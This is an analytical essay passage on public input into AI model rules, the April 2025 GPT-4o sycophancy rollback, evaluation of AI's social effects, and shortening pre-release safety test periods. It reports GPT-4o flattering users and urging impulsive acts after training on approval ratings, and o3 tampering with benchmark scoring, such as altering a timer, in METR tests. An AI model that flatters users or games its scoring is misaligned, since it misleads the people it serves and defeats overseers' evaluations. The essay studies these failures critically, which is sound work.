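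The suggestion reached a commercial product in March 2024, when Anthropic released its Claude 3 models. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the company's document on those models, reports that Anthropic added a principle about disability because of the public process. It credits the principle with reducing stereotype bias, which is a firmer claim than the experiment supports. Most of the other principles were the same as those Anthropic had published in May 2023. About half the ideas in the public constitution already overlapped with the company's own, so it had less to add than a list of 75 principles might suggest. Still, one new principle is a modest result for participants who had read that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab".

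In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. The company had come to believe that a model needs to understand those reasons to exercise good judgement in new situations. Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but its announcement doesn't mention a public process. The change may make sense for training, but it makes public input harder to organise, because commenting on a long argument takes much more time than voting on a one-sentence rule.

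### OpenAI's collective alignment work

In 2023 OpenAI launched a grant programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, to fund outside experiments in how the public could help decide what rules AI systems should follow. According to OODA Loop, a technology news site, the projects included video-chat interfaces, platforms for crowdsourced audits of models, and ways to turn people's beliefs into a form developers could use in fine-tuning. The company then formed a Collective Alignment team. OpenAI described the team's task as designing a complete process for collecting outside views and using them to train models.

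The team worked on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) reports that pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some changes.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a fuller study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. OpenAI didn't ask them to read the Spec. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. They could therefore see the behaviour they were judging, whereas Anthropic's participants could not.

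OpenAI compared their views with the Spec by having its GPT-5 Thinking model use it to rank the same answers. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time, and particularly often on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, and another model might interpret it differently. OpenAI had also trained this model on data about human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants' than the Spec alone would have.

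OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. In the other, a model found the disagreements, drafted changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the public's. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But the automated method would be easier to expand, because a researcher can't read comments from a very large number of people.

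OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, also considering its safety policy and product plans. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the guidance on political content changed. It lists two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt, one to allow tailored political content and the other to allow erotica for adults.

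There were good reasons for caution about both. A political message written for one reader can seem harmless on its own, but millions of them from one campaign can have a large effect. Participants had judged single answers, so they had no reason to think about that. OpenAI also hadn't asked them to weigh erotica against children's safety or the risk of emotional reliance on a chatbot. But it didn't take its final proposals back to the participants, so they couldn't say whether it had understood them or whether these risks would have changed their minds.

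OpenAI returned to the same data in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which published about 15,000 criteria, many in participants' own words, for good and bad answers to 986 prompts. A shorter version usually keeps the four highest-rated compatible criteria for each prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion called for relevant Islamic context and another for no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The shorter version includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants.

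They tested the criteria with 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original study. Given two new answers, people preferred the one that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Hitzig and colleagues present the criteria as a way to measure how a model's behaviour differs from people's preferences, and stress that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's. The 2025 study, by contrast, produced proposals that the company could accept or reject.

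### Meta's community forums

Meta gave participants more opportunity to discuss the issues. It ran its forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which uses a method called deliberative polling. Participants take a survey, learn about the subject, discuss it in small groups and then take the survey again. The aim is to find out how people's views change when they have time to consider a question. Unlike participants in a consensus conference, they don't write a joint report.

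Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in the October 2023 forum on chatbots. A year later, 887 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents. According to the Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, their main questions were how agents should provide proactive, personalised experiences and how agents and users should interact. The second forum included countries often missing from American technology companies' consultations.

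The 2023 forum made some participants more positive about AI. According to *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*, 49.8 per cent of the 393 American participants thought at the start that AI had a positive impact, and more than half thought so afterwards. A couple of people changing their minds would have been enough to create that majority, so the shift may have been small. A company that sells AI products also has a conflict of interest in running such an event, because it benefits when people leave more favourable to AI. Stanford's role and its publication of the results provide some protection against this.

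It is harder to see what the forums changed at Meta. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, says the company published the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them. Meta says it works with its teams to "inform product and policy decisions" and that the forums often address long-term questions. This explains how the findings reach decision-makers, but not what those people did with them. Anthropic named a principle it added to Claude 3, which is much stronger evidence of an effect.

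### Behaviour and release

All three companies asked the public how models should behave, but there is no sign that the answers affected whether or when they released a model. Huang and colleagues state that their method doesn't cover public input into governance decisions. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3 mentions the public process in its account of training. Its section on release decisions covers testing, gradual access and the company's safety framework, but not public input.

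The exercises also left participants little room to raise the question themselves. The organisers would presumably have removed a Polis statement proposing that Anthropic delay its next model, because a constitution couldn't put it into effect. OpenAI's participants ranked four answers, so they had to put one first even if they thought the model wasn't ready for release. In the SPICE project, by contrast, the public dialogue informed the decision on whether to allow the balloon trial.

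A more recent survey suggests that people do have opinions about these larger decisions. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, and Anthropic (2026) published the results. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43 per cent trusted independent experts. Asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47 per cent put legal liability for AI companies among their top three choices, and 27 per cent included slowing development for safety.

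Anthropic says that the companies building AI should not be the only ones to set its direction. It connects the survey results to its policy proposals, which include mandatory independent testing and government power to block dangerous releases. The results may help support such a law, but Anthropic doesn't say that they will affect the release of any particular model.

### Arguments for and against participation

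The main argument for public participation is legitimacy. A few companies choose the default behaviour of systems that millions of people use, and most of those people have no say in who runs the companies. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people with different values may still accept the result of a fair process. Polis gave each participant an equal chance to vote and propose statements, but Anthropic controlled which principles entered its product, which limited the legitimacy the vote could provide.

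*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, objects more broadly that a thorough company constitution can appear to resolve questions that should remain open to public debate. Whether militaries should use AI to choose bombing targets, for example, is a matter for legislatures, treaties and democratic publics. A public consultation could worsen this problem by making a company's decision look more democratic than it is. Huang and colleagues also worry that their method could distract from the need for public input into governance.

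This is a good reason not to treat consultations as a substitute for law, but a weaker reason not to hold them. Legislatures are unlikely to decide whether a chatbot should tell horror stories or how much religious context it should give in an answer about Senegal. Somebody has to choose these defaults, and the company will probably choose better ones if it knows what users think.

Participation can also bring in knowledge that developers lack. People who experience a harm are often the first to recognise it, and the disability principle shows how their concerns could influence a model. However, a sample of 1,000 will contain only about ten people from a group that makes up one per cent of the population. Even in a much larger survey, they would answer the same questions as everyone else. A company that wants to know how its model fails blind users would learn more from a few long sessions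 with them.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that Anthropic's process is a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus reduces this problem by protecting the smaller of the two voting groups. It does less for a minority whose members are spread across both groups, because the other participants can outvote them in each.

Another objection is that companies frame the questions. Anthropic wrote the first statements and decided which contributions were relevant, and OpenAI chose the prompts. Some of this is hard to avoid, since participants in Anthropic's pilots were often confused without examples. Anthropic and OpenAI reduced the problem by letting people add their own statements and by publishing the data, so that outsiders can check how the companies selected and interpreted those statements. A company could go further and let participants choose some of the questions, as citizens do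 in a consensus conference.

None of the companies had a duty to respond to what people told them. A company could promise in advance to answer each well-supported proposal with a reason and, if it agrees, a date for the change. Participants could then check whether it had kept its word. Answering proposals this way would not be an unreasonable burden, since OpenAI has already given some reasons for rejecting proposals. But companies should not have to adopt every popular proposal, because participants may not see risks that appear only at scale.

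## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and social analysis inside companies

ChatGPT users also give OpenAI feedback less formally, by rating answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In April 2025 the company used these ratings as an extra reward signal when it trained an update to its GPT-4o model. The update made the chatbot excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

Researchers call this fault sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, in which a model makes its answers look better to the people judging them without improving the answers.

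OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), is short and attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains how the company tested the update and why it went ahead with the release. Willison (2025) called the first "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem, the kind of report engineers write after a service fails. Both are the company's own version of events, but the second is more believable because it includes details that reflect badly on OpenAI.

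### How the update passed its review

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch. For each update, staff often try many small training changes separately and then combine them in one model. The April 2025 update was meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback probably added to the problem because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

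The finished model then went through several kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality, using prepared sets of questions | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Not designed to detect flattery |
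| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

The expert testers were experienced staff who knew OpenAI's Model Spec well and spent a lot of time talking to each new version. Some worried about a change in tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few subjective doubts. It launched the update because the trial users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

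The users' response was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the same kind of ratings were among the A/B test results it examined. If people reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the change will look like an improvement in a trial that relies on their ratings. The expert testers instead assessed whether the model's behavior followed the Model Spec.

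The Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI's launch process did not test for it. A company can consult a thousand people about its rules, as OpenAI did that year, and still release a model that breaks one of them if it does not test for compliance.

In OpenAI's defence, the testers' warning was vague. The company doesn't say how often the testers had similar concerns about updates that turned out well. If they had doubts about every change of tone, it would be easier to understand why managers relied on the metrics instead.

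### The withdrawal and the new rules

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced much of the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

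This was a fairly correctable decision by Collingridge's standard. OpenAI found the mistake within days and took about one more day to reverse it. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI acknowledged that the update had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. People who took its advice over the weekend may have found their own decisions harder to reverse.

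The second account promises several changes to the review process:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, including made-up facts, deception and personality, can block a launch. This applies even when the evidence is only a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good.
- The launch process will include tests for sycophancy.
- Hands-on testing will count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates will have an extra "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try the model and report back before launch.
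- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected few people to notice.

The first change matters most because it turns the testers' advice into a possible reason to stop a launch. It still falls short of a full stage gate. OpenAI doesn't say who decides to block a launch, or how many testers have to be worried, and how worried, before it does so.

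OpenAI published both accounts within ten days of the launch, too early to show whether it kept these promises. Results from a sycophancy test would show that OpenAI runs the test, but not that a bad result would stop a release. A launch that OpenAI delayed because of a model's personality would be much better evidence. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over security, so that delay doesn't settle the matter. The first account also mentions looking for ways to bring "democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour. The collective alignment study of August 2025 fits that description, although OpenAI had started consulting the public before the update went wrong.

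### What a test score leaves out

A typical benchmark gives a model a fixed set of questions and scores each answer. This works well for mathematics, but less well for conversations with a man who tells a chatbot every evening for a month that his colleagues are plotting against him. Each sympathetic reply might look acceptable by itself, and any harm would come from their combined effect over the month.

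Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, write that the psychological effects people have linked to relying too much on chatbots come from patterns of interaction over time and not from any single output. They propose starting by asking the people in a particular setting what worries them. In their example, a school fears that teachers and students will let a chatbot make decisions for them. The evaluators turn this worry into behaviour they can observe, such as whether people still check the chatbot's material, and design tests around it. Schwartz and colleagues admit that many teams may not have the resources for this kind of work.

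Research at Anthropic also helps to explain why OpenAI's user trial was misleading. According to NDTV's *What Mrinak Sharma Was Working On Before Quitting Anthropic*, Sharma, who led the company's safeguards research team, and his colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort a person's view of reality or lead them to act against their own values. Severe risks appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations but were more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle choices. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for such harm.

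At that rate, a trial of 10,000 conversations would contain fewer than ten severe cases, and those might even raise the average rating. The study concerns a different chatbot and can't show how many people the GPT-4o update harmed, but it supports OpenAI's explanation that a user's approval is a poor guide to whether a conversation was good for them.

### Google DeepMind's three levels

A framework that could have exposed this gap had existed for a year and a half. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, divides evaluation into three levels: what the system can do and what it produces, how people interact with it, and how it affects society, the economy and the environment. Evaluators can work on all three at once rather than in sequence.

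The framework borrows from safety engineering. Engineers once judged a system safe by checking each part separately, but this fails when people and software interact in many ways. OpenAI's update is a small example of the same problem, since each change looked harmless until the company combined them.

At the capability level, OpenAI could have written a few hundred messages in which a user states a false belief or describes a reckless plan, then counted how often the new and old versions agreed. This would have taken little effort and would probably have caught the problem before launch, since the flattery became obvious within two days. The most immediate failure was therefore the lack of a fairly ordinary test, which OpenAI could have added without a sociologist. Social analysis would have helped earlier, by giving someone a reason to test for flattery.

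Evaluations of human interaction examine how a system affects the person using it. Weidinger and colleagues suggest controlled experiments on whether people trust a system too much or rely on it too heavily, and longer studies for slower effects. For this update, volunteers could have discussed a real decision with one of the two versions for several weeks. Researchers could then have compared how certain they became and whether they still asked anyone else for advice. OpenAI's A/B test also involved real users, but it recorded whether they liked the model, not how it affected them. Waiting weeks for a study would delay every update, so a company might reasonably save such studies for larger changes, or run them continuously and apply the lessons to the next version.

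The effects on society are the hardest to predict. Weidinger and colleagues note that a harm can be too small to detect in individual conversations but become noticeable across a whole population. If a chatbot makes each user slightly more confident in a bad idea, nobody may notice until millions have used it. The update was available for too short a time to study such effects. Before a launch, researchers can look at comparable technologies such as social media. *Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models* (Davies, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that recommendation systems designed to maximise engagement suggest harmful content far more often than other systems do. That history was a reason to be suspicious of a chatbot trained on users' approval.

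Weidinger and colleagues also reviewed the evaluations they knew of in October 2023. Most were at the capability level, and three-quarters covered only text. They found a particular lack of tests for harms to human autonomy. Their example is a chatbot that wins a person's trust and then nudges them into unsafe behaviour.

### What developers report about social effects

A later survey, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), examined how much companies tell the public about related effects. It covered 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 183 sources that appeared after release, such as academic papers and leaderboards. Outsiders produced 152 of these later sources and developers produced 13. The other 18 contain developers' results for their own models and other companies' models.

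The survey covers seven subjects and scores each source from 0 to 3 on each of them. A 0 means the source reports no evaluation, and a 1 means only a vague mention. A 2 means concrete results with little explanation of the method, and a 3 means enough detail for a reader to understand and interpret the results. The averages for four large developers' release reports were:

| Subject | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI | Outside studies of OpenAI's models |
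|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.22 | 1.80 | 1.50 | 1.47 | 2.8 |
| Sensitive content | 1.33 | 1.80 | 1.75 | 1.29 | 2.8 |
| Unequal performance | 0.67 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 3.0 |
| Environmental costs | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.75 | 0.29 | 2.6 |
| Privacy | 0.11 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 2.5 |
| Financial costs | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.24 | None found |

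The last subject is the people who label training data and screen harmful material, often for low pay. Developers mention them in only about 12 per cent of their reports.

Across all the developers, release reports scored 0.72 on average and outside evaluations 2.62. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, because Reuel and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed papers on these seven subjects, so each paper they found was bound to discuss at least one of them in some depth. A release report has to cover everything, and they gave it a zero for each subject it left out. The scores also measure how much a developer published, and a company may have done tests it never reported. Still, outsiders can't supply all of the missing information. They can test a model for stereotypes, but only the developer knows how much energy the training used or whom it paid to label the data.

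Reporting has become less detailed over time. The average score across all seven subjects was 0.69 for models released in early 2024 and 0.28 for those released in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 0.66 in the third. Some quarters include only a few models, so the average can change depending on which companies released one. Comparisons within one company are more reliable. Meta's reporting on bias scored 3 for Llama 2 in 2023 and 1 for Llama 4 in 2025. Environmental reporting fell sharply across the industry after the third quarter of 2023, but Meta's scored 3 for both models.

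In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed people from commercial and non-profit developers about the reasons. Some were practical. Bias depends heavily on context, good tests don't exist for many of these effects, and designing new tests takes time and staff. One non-profit developer couldn't work out its emissions because companies that rent out computing power wouldn't say where their data centres were.

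Other reasons were commercial or political. One interviewee at a company said bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies reported nothing about it to avoid looking bad. According to the interviews, companies pay more attention to toxic and offensive content because it is easier to measure and managers understand the reputational risk. One person said evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation.

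The sample was small and anonymous, so it can't show how common these motives are. But the interviewees' explanation fits the trend in environmental impact reporting well. Developers had reported this impact in some detail in 2022, so not knowing how can't be why they stopped.

Even a perfect score in this survey would not have prevented the flattery, because the survey covers what developers can assess before a model has a particular use. It leaves out effects that depend on how people use the model, such as misplaced trust. OpenAI also writes public safety reports for major launches, and it had expected this update to be minor.

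### Social researchers on the payroll

Some researchers study a company's social effects as its employees, unlike the visiting social scientists in university laboratories. The best-known group is Anthropic's societal impacts team, led by Deep Ganguli. The Verge's *Anthropic’s quest to study the negative effects of AI is under pressure* counted nine people on the team in late 2025, out of more than 2,000 at the company. Their job was to find and publish "inconvenient truths" about how people use AI and how it affects them. No large competitor had a direct equivalent, according to Tom's Hardware Italia's *Queste nove persone proteggono il mondo dall'IA*.

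The team's main advantage is access to data. It built a tool called Clio that groups conversations with Claude by topic, so that staff can see what people use the chatbot for without reading individual conversations. Znews' *Nhóm 9 làm việc 'không ai dám' với AI* describes how two employees used Clio to check Anthropic's safety monitoring. They found that the company's filters had missed a network of bots using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. Anthropic improved its detection, and the employees published their findings so that other companies could look for the same weakness.

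The team also helped build regular tests of how people could misuse Claude in elections, and Anthropic's safeguards team used the results to set its priorities. Outsiders could not easily have changed the company's safeguards and priorities in these ways, but neither example involves a model that Anthropic delayed or withheld. Ganguli was the team's main contact with senior management but rarely spoke directly to Amodei, the chief executive.

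Anthropic created the Anthropic Institute on 11 March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic forms institute to study long-term AI risks facing society* (2026). The institute combines the societal impacts team, the economic researchers and the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do. The Decoder reports that it has around 30 people. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, leads it, and Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026) reports that he was still in charge in November. Having a founder as its head should give the researchers more direct access to the company's leadership than they had before.

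Anthropic says the institute will use information that only the builders of frontier models have, and that its findings will influence how the company acts. One of its first recruits, Zoë Hitzig, came from OpenAI to connect the economic research to model training. That could bring social research into model development, though the announcement gives the institute no formal role in release decisions.

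OpenAI has organised its social research differently. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was disbanding its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Readiness team and distributing the staff among other teams. Its economic researchers also moved. OpenAI also had people studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) links to studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In its second account, OpenAI admits that this research was not yet part of the launch process when the flattering update went out, so the people deciding on the launch had no procedure for using relevant expertise the company already had.

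### The dispute over publication

In late 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* attributes the claims to four anonymous sources, who said this reluctance had contributed to at least two employees leaving the economic research team. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, he saw a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that he now works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

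OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. It said it had hired a chief economist and was studying AI's uses and benefits as well as its effects on society. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued that the company should act as a responsible leader and take responsibility for outcomes. A company that causes an economic problem ought to work on solutions, and research on benefits isn't propaganda just because the company likes the findings. But a team with a wider scope can still find it harder to publish bad news, so OpenAI's reply doesn't really answer the complaint. The anonymous claims are also hard for outsiders to check because they concern research that the company may not have released.

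Davies and colleagues describe an older case at Facebook and Instagram, where internal studies found that simple changes to the recommendation algorithms could reduce harm to teenagers' mental health. The changes also reduced advertising revenue, so the companies never adopted them at scale, and they closed the teams that had done the research. Davies and colleagues argue that social scientists should take part in every stage of AI development. They hope companies will see a financial reason to agree, since socially responsible firms tend to perform better in the long run. That evidence comes from business in general, and at Facebook and Instagram the financial incentive worked against acting on the research.

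Anthropic's team has published unwelcome findings about its own product, which counts in its favour. Clark also told reporters that he had no concerns about the institute's funding. But the team's best-documented discoveries so far have been fairly easy to act on. Catching spammers costs Anthropic very little and may even save computing power. A finding that people like Claude more when it is bad for them would be a harder test, because acting on it could make the product less popular.

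## Shrinking test periods from GPT-4 to o3

Even a company willing to act on bad test results has to give its testers enough time to find problems. Journalists have reported that testing time at OpenAI fell from six months for GPT-4 in March 2023 to one week for GPT-4o in May 2024 and days for o3 in April 2025. Much of this reporting relies on unnamed employees and testers. The fall looks less steep in OpenAI's own documents, partly because the press figures cover different kinds of work.

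| | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press reports | Six months | One week | Days |
| What the press figure covers | Testing in general | Tests for catastrophic risks | Evaluations by staff and outside groups |
| OpenAI's documents | Recruitment of outside experts began seven months before release | Outside testers had access from about ten weeks before release | One outside group, METR, worked for 15 days |
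| Version tested | Apparently more than one | Snapshots from different stages of training, then the launch model | Early checkpoints and final launch candidates |

### Six months for GPT-4

The six-month figure comes from a Financial Times investigation, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The figure is compatible with GPT-4's system card, where OpenAI wrote that it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to probe the model and give feedback.

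The passage appears in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, where the Substack writer miclchen lists published test periods. An AI model did much of the research for the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so figures found only there deserve some caution. miclchen notes that a recruitment date doesn't show how long anyone had access. An expert who joined in August may have had months with the model, while one who joined in February may have had only a few weeks.

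OpenAI referred to feedback on "the GPT-4 models", which suggests that the experts saw several versions. Those who tested in the autumn probably didn't have the exact version released to the public in March. OpenAI was also using GPT-4 internally for roughly the same six months, so the wait wasn't only for testing.

### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply a new protocol for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In a July 2024 Washington Post story, also carried by the Sun Journal, three anonymous sources said that OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May and that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite employees' complaints.

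A representative of the team that ran the tests, also anonymous, confirmed that the tests took one week. He said this was long enough but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". His team had held practice runs in the preceding weeks and had booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reads the results and advises OpenAI's leaders internally, that the group would have little time for analysis. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners. She said it had held back some multimedia features for more safety work and would allow more time in future.

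The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether a week was enough. Even the employees who objected had expected the model to pass.

GPT-4o also received testing beyond that week. According to the system card quoted by miclchen, outside red teamers had access to snapshots of the model from early March, about ten weeks before the launch, until late June, about six weeks after it. But the snapshots came from different stages of training, and OpenAI doesn't state how long any one person had access.

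In April, OpenAI's testing team and company leaders also agreed that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was sensible by Collingridge's standard, because it made a late discovery much easier to act on. It also shows how committed the company was to its launch date, since it planned to change the model rather than delay the launch. The plan still depended on a handful of advisers recognising a problem in the little time they had.

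### Days for o3

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) cites eight people familiar with the matter, who also said that tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources. OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini the following week.

The newspaper's sources also complained that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then kept developing the model, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Another complaint was that OpenAI had done too little fine-tuning for its safety tests. It had committed to training special versions of its models to see how much they could help someone make, for example, a biological weapon, but the newspaper reported that it had done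 this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini includes such a result for GPT-4o but for no newer model.

Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI credited automated testing with much of the time saved and pointed out that no common standard requires fine-tuning tests.

Automation plausibly explains part of the change. In one night, a computer can run thousands of test questions that once took people weeks. Automation helps less when evaluators have to invent a test for a new ability or work out why a model failed an old one. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, find that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt existing ones or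 repeat tests that went wrong. The GPT-4o update that flattered users, which OpenAI launched about a week after o3, scored well on prepared tests, but none of them measured flattery.

OpenAI's system card for o3 describes outside testing in more detail than the press reports do. The company gave outside testers early checkpoints and final launch candidates. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body, tested the models' cyber and biological capabilities. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested those as well as chemical capabilities and autonomy, and examined an early version of the safeguards.

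METR, the non-profit evaluator, worked on earlier checkpoints for 15 days according to OpenAI, or three weeks according to METR. Both periods are longer than the "days" reported by the Financial Times, but the newspaper's sources may have been describing other testers. METR had only six days with o1-preview in September 2024, so its time with OpenAI's reasoning models had grown. Some readers took METR's complaint about o3 to mean that this time had shrunk, and All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* carries a correction on this point.

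TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it did the evaluation in "a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected that more effort would have drawn a better performance out of the model. A short test may therefore underestimate a model's abilities, which is the worse error when those abilities are dangerous.

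METR still found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1 per cent of its attempts. One task was to make a piece of code run faster, and in 5 of 24 experiments the model successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by altering the timer. METR did not conclude that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk. It saw no sign in o3's outputs that the model was deliberately hiding its abilities, but warned that such behaviour might not be visible there.

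According to OpenAI's summary, METR also thought that outsiders can give only limited assurances by testing a model after training, and may need to test it during development too. A longer test period after training would not fully address this concern.

### Outside testers' access after o3

Other evaluators have since published how much time they had. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from September 2026, reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, had agreed to an already short five business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but received four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment.

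NPR's figure for Astra and miclchen's for the other models give this picture:

| Model and release date | Tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
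| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days |

These periods don't shrink steadily. METR's longest test period was for GPT-5, when it received a first checkpoint four weeks before the release and shared preliminary results six days before, but the two shortest periods are from 2026. The list leaves out the many releases for which nobody published a figure, and some entries count calendar days while others count working days.

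Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave it one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Apollo expected that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop. Its refusal was more useful to the public than a hurried pass would have been, but Anthropic still released the model on 5 February.

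Some tests happen too late to affect the first release. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers an OpenAI model released to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. Before that release, SecureBio tested the biological knowledge and skills of what it understood to be a representative launch candidate, with the content filters switched off. It assessed the safeguards only afterwards, and found that the model refused 66 per cent of high-risk biological requests, while the best models refuse over 90 per cent. Because this release was limited, OpenAI could still act on the result before opening the model to more people.

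Testers also lack access and information. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often can't examine a model's internal workings, that their access is inconsistent, and that the information they receive about the model is limited and often unverifiable. OpenAI gave METR a subset of its internal results for o3. In another evaluation, it assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own, which was better than nothing, but METR could not check this. Missing information does more damage when test periods are short, because evaluators have to spend some of their few days finding out what the developer already knows.

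### Government tests that led to fixes

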